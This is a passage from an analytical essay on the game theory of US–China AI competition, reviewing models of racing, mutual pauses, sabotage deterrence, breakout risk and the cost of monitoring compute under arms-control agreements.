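Hendrycks and colleagues do not recommend an open race for dominance either, because they expect a state that sees its rival approaching a decisive advantage to sabotage the rival's project. It would start with covert means, such as degrading a training run, and strike data centres as a last resort. It would have a motive whether the project succeeded or escaped its makers' control, since either outcome would threaten other states. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine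 of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they propose that governments state clearly which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent.

In Powell's framework, sabotage gives A an option besides refusing a deal, and refusal is useless if B will develop the technology anyway. With c at 5, A would lose 20 of the prize to B's new strength. If A gave up 2 to attempt sabotage that worked half the time, its expected loss would be 12, and its implied k would fall from 2 to 1.2. B might also decide not to try for dominance if it expected sabotage.

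This works only if A can recognise a dangerous project, reach it and survive the response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could stop progress permanently, because better algorithms and chips don't depend on any one data centre. AI systems might also become good enough at repairing software to keep saboteurs out. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either government going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and compare the risk to the one the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis.

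An early attack on a rival's AI project is more likely to work but harder to justify, and by the time the evidence is clear the project may be secure or finished. Nuclear weapons also make attacks on data centres dangerous, for the same reason that they make an AI lead hard to use.

### What each view implies for k

The earlier technology deal, which gave A 10 and B 20, can show how these views affect cooperation. The table gives A's implied k under different assumptions about how much the deal raises B's chance of winning a war from 0.5 and how much a war would cost B. A signs if k is 1 or less.

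| Rise in B's chance of winning | c = 5 | c = 20 | c = 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 |

In this example, k is 3.5 and A refuses if an AI lead is decisive and fighting causes small losses. But k is 0 if advances spread so fast that B's chance of winning hardly changes, however large the losses from war, or if nuclear forces remain secure, however good B's models are. In practice, k would probably stay above zero, since a leader could still use cyberattacks or cut off supplies and lose much less than it would in a nuclear war.

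Unlike the other routes, the nuclear route could change both quantities at once. A lead that left B's arsenal unmatched and A's retaliation unlikely would move the two states from the last column towards the first, so k could jump straight from 0 to 3.5. A government that feels safe today may therefore still worry about an agreement that lets its rival continue certain kinds of research.

### Why uncertainty can block a deal

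In the table, A knows how useful B's lead will be. Suppose instead that c is 15 and A sees a 30 per cent chance that the lead will raise B's chance of winning by 0.5, and a 70 per cent chance that it will do nothing. A loses 35 of the prize if B's chance rises, so its expected loss is 10.5, slightly more than the 10 it gains from the deal. A refuses, even though the lead will probably be harmless. If A knew for certain that B's chance would rise by 0.15, the average of the two cases, it would lose nothing and sign. Small gains in strength are harmless when war is costly, so A's decision depends mainly on the chance of a very large one.

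Disagreement about whether a lead will yield power can also prevent a deal, if the leader is more confident than the follower. Suppose B leads and A offers to pay it to stop. If the race goes on, B may win 50 units of the prize from A, and each side loses 3 units by racing. If both put B's chance of success at 0.2, B expects to gain 7 by racing and A expects to lose 13, so any payment between those amounts suits both. But if B puts the chance at 0.4 and A puts it at 0.1, B wants at least 17 and A will pay at most 8. If the beliefs were reversed, agreement would be easy, because B would accept as little as 2 and A would pay up to 23.

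Talking is unlikely to remove the disagreement, because a leading state has reason to exaggerate its strength to get more in return for restraint. AI makes such claims harder to check. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of it are often wrong. A state may not know that a rival has broken into its networks. Two governments could each expect to win a confrontation, which makes both failed negotiations and war more likely.

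The early nuclear age offers a partial comparison. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), contrast the Baruch Plan of 1946 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Baruch Plan was an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other, and they expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. However, the treaty mainly restrained countries without nuclear weapons, so it is weaker evidence that a leader will accept limits on itself once it knows what its lead is worth.

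## When a shared danger outweighs a rival's lead

A government's gains from an AI lead come mostly at its rival's expense. Loss of control over AI, however, means that people can no longer constrain what a powerful AI system does, and if that system could overwhelm armies, neither its makers nor their rivals would be safe from it.

Suppose A and B share a prize of 100 equally, and an uncontrolled system destroys all of it. Each would lose 50, and the gap between them would stay the same. In Grieco's formula, each state's utility would fall by 50 whatever the value of k. In Snidal's version it would fall by 50 × (1 − r), which is a loss unless r is 1. The contest is therefore no longer zero-sum, because both sides can lose at once, and even bitter enemies would both gain by preventing the destruction.

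A smaller accident might harm only one side. An AI system that crippled only the leader's power grid would help the follower. The case for restraint therefore depends on accidents bad enough to harm both countries, and it holds only if a state can make them less likely by slowing down.

### Why racing makes a disaster more likely

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the model that much later work builds on. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

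A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e = 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Like Grieco's k, e does not distinguish dislike of a rival from a well-founded fear of what the rival would do if it won.

Suppose two teams are competing and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of the rival is worth e if the AI works, which has probability s, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/2, because it has an even chance of winning and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(2e). If μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is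 50 per cent. If μ = 1 and e = 0.5, each chooses complete safety.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ = 1:

| What each team knows | e = 1 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

The race is more dangerous here when teams have some knowledge than when they have none. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. With five teams that know nothing and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

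The model assigns a payoff of 0 to both a disaster and defeat by the most hated rival, so at high enmity a team has little reason to prefer defeat to disaster. The model therefore cannot represent a government that fears extinction much more than a rival's dominance.

### Four outcomes for two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a disaster be far worse than defeat. They also replaced the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Four quantities determine which choice is better for a state:

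- The capability gap (Δ) is how far the leader is ahead, counting computing power, research progress and wealth. It is 0 when the two states are level.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, if losing is no worse than winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) is how far below zero a state rates a loss of control. Both states bear it, whoever caused it.
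- Technological uncertainty (σ) is how much luck affects the result. When σ is low, a small gap almost decides who wins.

In this model, there is a 15 per cent chance of losing control if the winning state raced and none if it paused. A pause lasts until development is safe, but one of the two states still wins the contest.

Take two level states with σ = 0.1 and W = 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82 per cent, where 1.5 is the 0.15 of safety it gives up divided by σ. Racing alone is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls below 0.5 once C exceeds 1.59. The same method gives a state's payoff in each situation:

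| | W = 1, C = 1 | W = 1, C = 2 | W = 0.7, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| It races and the other pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| It pauses and the other races | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.27 |

When W and C are both 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising C to 2 turns it into a trust dilemma, in which a state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Lowering W to 0.7 has the same effect even if C stays at 1, because a state that can tolerate defeat has less to gain by cutting corners.

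For two evenly matched states with σ = 0.1, neither gains by breaking a mutual pause when C is at least 2.59W − 1. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 cuts this minimum from 1.59 to 0.81. It also lowers the value of C at which a state would pause even if its rival raced.

| Outcome | W = 1 | W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.59 | C below 0.81 |
| Trust: both pause or both race | C from 1.59 to 8.86 | C from 0.81 to 5.91 |
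| Both pause | C above 8.86 | C above 5.91 |

Roussel and colleagues' remaining outcome, in which only the leader pauses, requires a gap between the two states. Disagreement over whether an AI lead would bring a decisive advantage is in effect disagreement about W. Doubts about the value of a lead therefore make a pause easier to sustain, even if nobody changes their mind about the danger.

These thresholds depend on several rough assumptions. Roussel and colleagues take the 15 per cent from surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on this scale. But those researchers were estimating the danger of advanced AI in general, not the extra danger from racing. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, C would have to be at least 2.93 for a mutual pause between level states at W = 1. If racing carried the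 full 15 per cent but pausing still left a 5 per cent risk, C would have to be at least 2.00.

A pause is easier when luck matters more in the race, because cutting corners then helps less. At σ = 0.2, the minimum falls from 1.59 to 0.76. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always builds it. If there were a chance that nobody could build it, both sides of the comparison would change.

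### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to a common American argument for racing, that China will build superintelligence anyway, so the United States must build it first. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, but argue that this makes the race too dangerous to be worthwhile. A rival might attack the project, as Hendrycks and colleagues also warn. The sudden jump in capability needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Whoever controlled it could also escape democratic checks at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather nobody raced than race alone, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

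In an example from Katzke and Futerman, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability q, it can expect 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so it should hold back when q is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that inspection could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

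The 11 per cent depends on how much better mutual restraint is than the best outcome a lone racer could get. In Roussel and colleagues' model, when the states are level, W = 1 and C = 2, a state must be 79 per cent sure that the other will pause. This falls to 42 per cent if W is 0.7, and to 20 per cent if W is 1 but C is 5. All of these are trust dilemmas, but in some a government could accept much weaker evidence that the other state will pause.

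In another example from Katzke and Futerman, a government needs even more confidence that its rival will hold back. It thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

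*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay, gives a rule for when building AI alone stops being worthwhile. If the rival holds back, a state that builds alone either wins or causes a disaster. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone has a negative expected value once the chance of disaster exceeds 10 per cent. If a disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not matter, because a rival that holds back cannot win.

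Fear of the rival's lead still affects how much trust a state needs. Suppose winning is worth 1, disaster is worth −9 and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. A state that rates defeat at −1 should hold back if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will too, while a state that rates defeat at −4 has to be at least 67 per cent sure. Shared danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but states that are more concerned about relative gains will still need stronger assurance that their rivals will hold back.

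The rule also assumes that two projects are no more dangerous than one, as *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows. In Conitzer's game, each player decides whether to let an AI system design its own successors. Doing so gives that player a benefit of 1 and does an expected damage of r to both players.

If the damage from two projects adds up, a player that goes ahead gains 1 − r whatever the other does. Both therefore go ahead when r is below 1, and neither does when it is above 1. When r is between 0.5 and 1, both end up worse off than if neither had gone ahead, as in a prisoner's dilemma. No value of r produces a trust dilemma. If a second project adds no danger, because such systems either always escape control or never do, the game becomes a trust dilemma when r is above 1. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be highly flammable. Neither would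 light candles alone, but if one does, the other may as well. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these two cases, so the danger might be large enough to frighten both governments and still leave each a reason to go ahead.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that could race to build AI able to replace human thinking on most tasks. They race when the advantage of being first exceeds the risk they perceive. When the perceived risk is larger, cooperation becomes more stable, though both may still race.

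### When only the follower races

So far, the examples of Roussel and colleagues' model have had two evenly matched states. Suppose instead that one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused (Δ = 0.2, with σ still 0.1). At W = 1 and C = 2, this leader pauses whatever the follower does, because it will probably win without the risk of racing. The follower then races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. The chance of a loss of control is about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both raced.

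The follower is always the harder state to keep in a mutual pause in this model. The minimum C at which it would join one rises with the gap:

| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | W = 1 | W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 0.81 |
| 73% | 2.79 | 1.65 |
| 88% | 3.56 | 2.19 |

In the model, the leader keeps its full lead during a pause. If the follower instead caught up by copying the leader's technology, a mutual pause would be worth 0.5 to the leader rather than 0.88. Racing while the follower paused would be worth 0.53, so the leader would break the pause. The follower therefore has an incentive to cheat when a pause preserves the lead, and the leader has one when the lead disappears.

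A follower that is very far behind may still want to race, but its racing matters less. At Δ = 0.5, racing raises its chance of winning only from 0.7 to 2.9 per cent, and the chance that it causes a disaster is about 0.4 per cent. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, reaches a similar result for a race over time in which states can wait for safer technology. A weak follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A follower is dangerous when it is both very hostile and close enough to have a chance if it takes less care over safety. China, some months behind, looks more like the second case, although the model does not define how many months count as close.

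### What rivals learn about each other

In a pause, each side needs a way to check what the other is doing, and checking reveals how strong the other side is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) asked in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* whether knowing a rival's strength makes a race safer. They extended Armstrong and colleagues' model so that the state with the higher score is likely, rather than certain, to win. Their measure of decisiveness, m, is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. It is the inverse of Roussel and colleagues' σ, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an m of 10.

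Knowing a rival's capability has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the follower has little hope of winning and the leader has little need to hurry. States that discover they are close cut back on safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot a numerical example with high enmity, in which public knowledge is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. The race is at least as safe when states know nobody's capability, including their own, as when each knows only its own.

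If the state with the higher score is certain to win, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by enmity. With an enmity of 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes every precaution, while one that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of one third, which means a two in three chance of disaster. The follower chooses 0.03. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, because each state then relies partly on the other's care.

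The Cold War illustrates how information about a rival's progress can affect a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence could not check the claim, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States built quickly, and in 1961 it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's four. By contrast, everyone could see the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. It revealed a close race, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

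These cases support the model only loosely. The same type of Soviet rocket carried Sputnik and was meant to carry warheads, so treating the missile race as secret and the space race as public splits a single programme in two. The cases also show how fast the two countries built, but not how much more likely an accident became.

The American and Chinese governments already know from published tests roughly how far apart their companies' models are, and the gap is small enough to worry both. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that if a few months' lead could decide the contest, more openness without limits on development might make both governments hurry. If inspectors also enforced a pause, a state that learned it was only slightly behind could not respond by openly cutting corners.

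### Why a greater danger may not stop a race

One objection is that even an enormous shared danger may not restrain anyone once a race is under way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players deciding when to deploy an AI that could do almost anything a person can. If the AI is safe, the first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, and if it is not, both players are ruined.

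Suppose the prize is worth 30, development costs 10, ruin costs each player 200 and the AI has an 85 per cent chance of being safe. Deploying first is worth 0.85 × 30 − 0.15 × 200 − 10 = −14.5. A player that lets its rival deploy first gets none of the prize but bears the same risk of ruin, so waiting is worth −30. Each player therefore prefers to deploy first, even at an expected loss. If ruin costs 2,000, the payoffs are −284.5 and −300. The difference is still 15.5, because both payoffs include the same expected cost of ruin. A larger danger only widens the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss. That range is about 12 to 47 when ruin costs 200 and about 12 to 365 when it costs 2,000.

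The calculation compares deploying first with deploying second. If neither player deployed, both would get 0, which is better than either −14.5 or −30. Tan assumes that the rival is about to deploy and that waiting would not make its AI any safer. These assumptions reasonably describe two governments that have nearly finished systems, no agreement and no way to watch each other. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win and so prevent a dangerous victory, which is why even a lone state pauses when C is high enough. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they don't change the payoffs. But in a trust dilemma, a pause can work anyway if it changes what each side expects the other to do.

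Tan's argument is stronger when each government trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own AI has an 85 per cent chance of being safe and the other's has 75 per cent. If ruin counts as a loss of 200, waiting is then worth −50, and the advantage of going first rises from 15.5 to 35.5. If ruin counts as a loss of 2,000, the advantage is 215.5, so greater fear of a catastrophe makes each side hurry more. Tan calls this extra motive a saviour premium, and notes that leaders of American AI companies have justified their efforts in much the same way.

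### Whose estimate of the danger counts

Governments act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, 61 per cent of Americans told pollsters that AI threatens humanity, and 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks at a summit in Britain. But a government can sign a declaration or open a safety institute whether it estimates C at 0.1 or 10. Much of this evidence also concerns the American public. For China, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* cites a speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned the loss of control, but acknowledges that an outsider cannot easily tell what it meant.

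The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose again that the states are level, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, but that one puts C at 3 and the other at 1. The less worried state races even if the other pauses. The more worried state would have joined a mutual pause, but it will not pause alone unless it puts C above 8.86, so it races too, and the less worried state decides the outcome. Katzke and Futerman assume that both states understand what superintelligence would mean, so their argument has the same weakness. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, a newsletter essay, points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders within one government may also read the same uncertainties differently.

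Two governments that agree about the danger may still fail to act on it if neither knows what the other believes. Suppose that both put C at 2, so that each would pause if it were 79 per cent sure that the other would. If each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other puts C below 1.59, it can be at most 70 per cent sure that the other will pause, so both race. Telling each other that they are frightened would not solve the problem, because a government that planned to race would say the same.

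## How long an agreement can hold against a secret advance

Two governments that don't trust each other can still pause AI development together if each would discover a secret advance by the other, called a breakout, in time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan models a leader and a follower that have both stopped improving their AI, and calculates how much time they would have to respond. In the model, that time shrinks as the pause goes on, even if neither side cheats.

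### How long a follower needs to catch up

In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. This is because most of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

Suppose the follower is 100 points of capability behind the leader and gains 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. It stays six months behind as long as the leader moves at the same speed. If the leader stops, the follower is still 31 points behind after six months. Diffusion then brings it only about 4 points a month, so it needs another six months to catch up. At steady speeds, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader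 stops. Here δ is 0.133 and u is 3.9.

In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. This figure follows from the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time, which Gan took from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), so it does not measure how much Chinese developers copy. In the steady-speed version, with the same 12-month catch-up time, the share is 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month lead.

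During a mutual pause, both sides keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a year of pause, the follower could therefore do research twice as fast as at the start. Its visible distance from the leader would not have changed, but a secret programme would now need only 8.61 months to catch up. After two years, it would need 5.74 months. Inspections that reliably found cheating within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

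### What each side gets from pausing, cheating and racing

Gan gives each state a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for full control of what happens afterwards. A state with half the control would therefore lose 3 in a catastrophe. Developing AI lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| What happens | The state's share of control | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
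| Both pause | Half | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | All | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | Half | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the other breaks out | None | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring gives the other side a chance to restart if it discovers cheating. If it finds out before the follower has caught up, both sides race and the cheater gets 1.0. If it finds out too late, the cheater gets 3.2. Complying is the better choice if the chance of discovery in time is at least 32 per cent. At 32 per cent, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, roughly the same as from complying.

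In the model, a secret programme is equally likely to be discovered in any month. With 12 months to respond, the agreement needs a discovery rate of at least 0.032 a month, at which a breakout would go unnoticed for 31 months on average. With 5.74 months, it needs a rate of 0.067. Monitoring costs each state 27 times the monthly rate, or about 0.86 in the first case and 1.81 in the second. A state gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it would accept the first cost but not the second.

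| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The race is worth 1.0, so both governments would renew the pause at month 18 but refuse at month 24. They would switch at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither government would pay for enough of them.

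This deterrence is weak. If a state is only just deterred, a breakout would still have a 68 per cent chance of success, and the state complies only because the consequences of failure are bad enough to outweigh the likely gain. A government that cared about the chance of being overtaken, and not only about its rival's incentives, would want a breakout to be less likely to succeed. Even if each state spent the full 1.5 at the start of the pause, a breakout would succeed about half the time.

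Gan's result is also about what is possible. As in any trust dilemma, both sides racing remains stable too, whatever the amount of monitoring.

### What brings the date forward or puts it off

The last date on which the two governments would renew the pause depends heavily on the price of monitoring. At half the price, they would keep renewing until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, after which the scheduled restart would come before a cheating follower could catch up. At twice the price, they would never start the pause. The time the leader needs to restart its own programme after discovering cheating matters nearly as much. If it needs one month, the last date falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9.

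Gan also considers a pause in which both countries do the same amount of safety research and inspectors check that they do. The research makes the pause safer, which raises its value from 2.5 to 2.6, so a breakout is less tempting and the last date moves to month 25.5. Faster growth in computing power would bring the date forward, to month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months instead of six. An agreement that also froze the stock of chips would stop the catch-up time from shrinking.

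A pause is harder to sustain between rivals of similar strength. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. At Gan's price the two would never agree to a pause, though at half that price they could. If the rivals are also equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the cheating side ahead, so the pause's length depends on how large a lead would be decisive. The pause can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it cannot begin if six months would be enough.

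Inequality in what each side expects from a race has the opposite effect. Gan assumes that each side would get half the control in a race. If the leader would instead get 55 per cent, the follower has less to gain from keeping things as they are, and the last date falls to month 10.8. At 60 per cent it falls to month 2.9. A leader that is far ahead therefore has more warning of a breakout but may face a follower with more reason to attempt one. The model does not link the two effects, so it cannot show which would be larger.

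A greater danger of catastrophe does not always help an agreement hold either. The 10 and 40 per cent in the payoffs stand for what governments might believe. Gan's simulation of AI development puts the chance of catastrophe at 2.3 per cent with a full 36-month pause and 80 per cent with a race. If governments believed those figures, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than restart, because a race would be so likely to kill everyone. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from breaking out. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement would then hold until month 10.4, if it had somehow survived the first six months.

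In a milder version of the simulation, a race carries a 28 per cent risk of shared catastrophe. The threat is believable from the start, but a pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. Fear of a shared catastrophe makes a pause attractive, but too much fear can remove the threat that protects the pause.

### How small a share a state would accept

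Gan assumes that a pause leaves each side with the same share of control it would have in a race. The shares add up to 1, so whatever one state loses the other gains. The assumption removes the realist's main worry, that a pause could shift control to a rival.

The payoffs can be used to relax this assumption, though Gan does not make this calculation. If a state's share under the pause is χ, the pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 4χ) − 0.2, or 0.7 + 3.6χ, before monitoring costs. A race with half the control is worth 1.0. The state therefore prefers the pause as long as its share stays above 0.3/3.6, or about 8 per cent, which means it would give up most of its influence to avoid the race.

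Most of that willingness comes from the danger. If a race carried the same 10 per cent risk as a pause, it would be worth 1.9, and the state would need a share of at least 33 per cent. It would accept less than half only because pausing saves 0.6 in costs. The same method gives the smallest acceptable share for states that expect more or less from a race:

| Share of control expected in a race | Smallest share accepted if racing is riskier (40% against 10%) | Smallest share accepted if racing adds no risk |
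|---|---|---|
| 20% | Any share | 3% |
| 50% | 8% | 33% |
| 80% | 28% | 63% |

A weak follower would accept almost any agreement, while a strong leader that doubted the danger would insist on keeping most of its advantage. The figures also depend on how much control is worth. If it were worth 8 instead of 4, a state that expected half the control in a race would need at least 21 per cent of it under an agreement, up from 8 per cent.

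However, a state may sign an agreement that it would then break. A state with 8 per cent of control under the pause is indifferent between the pause and a race, so it loses nothing if it is caught cheating, and it would cheat no matter how many inspectors there were. With Gan's monitoring price and a 12-month window, a state that expects half the control in a race needs about 43 per cent under the pause for the agreement to hold even on the first day. At half the price, it needs about 35 per cent. Monitoring costs therefore determine whether a state's willingness to accept an unequal deal is useful to its partner.

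The value of control affects the length of the pause in a similar way. If it is 8, and the pause again leaves the shares equal, the last date falls from month 18.9 to about month 11. If it is 2, a successful breakout is worth 1.6, the same as the pause, so nobody has a reason to cheat. A government that fears its rival's dominance twice as much therefore needs to monitor the same agreement more closely.

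### Whether a breakout would be decisive

Gan notes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the monitoring price and the chances of catastrophe are also illustrative. The dates are useful for comparing agreements, but they do not predict how long a treaty would last. The claim that the time to respond shrinks is more robust, because it requires only that a follower's computing power grow while its rival stands still.

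The most important assumption is that a follower wins once it has passed the frozen leader, and Gan's own simulation makes this doubtful. If a follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the follower passes the leader after a year. The follower then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule with the chips it has accumulated and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6.

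A breakout is therefore worth 3.2 to the follower only if it can use a temporary lead to gain something lasting, such as by disabling the leader's data centres. Those who doubt that a lead of some months gives usable power should also doubt that the follower would be tempted, and would worry more about a secret advance by the leader. Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond to such an advance. If that time also shrinks as chips accumulate, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the last date is month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

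The model also leaves out false alarms. An inspector who wrongly reported a breakout could restart the race between two states that had both complied, and each might suspect the other of inventing the report as an excuse to resume racing.

### Finding a secret project

Achieving the monitoring rate in Gan's model would take a great deal of practical work, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides into checking that monitored chips are used within the rules, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding existing chips that a state has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because a few companies dominate the supply. ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

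They expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the rest, because better algorithms will let smaller facilities do forbidden work. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. By their account, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but has located only 15 per cent of them in specific buildings. Epoch AI searched only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with spies and inspectors should do better.

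The follower in Gan's main example would be hard to find. Its own research amounts to what 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power could do, because the rest of its progress comes from diffusion. If the leader had a million H100s, that would be 17,000 chips, which would fit into two sites below the 10-megawatt limit. A leader can reduce this danger by protecting its models and methods from copying. Halving diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time at the start of the pause from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5.

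Rules on research are harder to check than rules on chips, since a few people can work on an algorithm with little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with research rules, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared companies or chips. It ranks them partly by how much they intrude on privacy.

### Why inspection can expose a state

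Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the larger drawback of monitoring is usually what the inspectors learn. A state must be open enough to prove it is complying, but not so open that its rival could use the information to attack it or win an arms race. They call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and no agreement is possible if one side needs more openness than the other can safely allow.

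In their model, if this trade-off did not exist, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspectors could watch everything, so any cheating would be seen and would lead to the same arms race as having no agreement. Both sides would rather save the money. The claim is strong because it implies that mistrust of a rival's intentions can lead to an arms race only when being watched would be too dangerous for a state.

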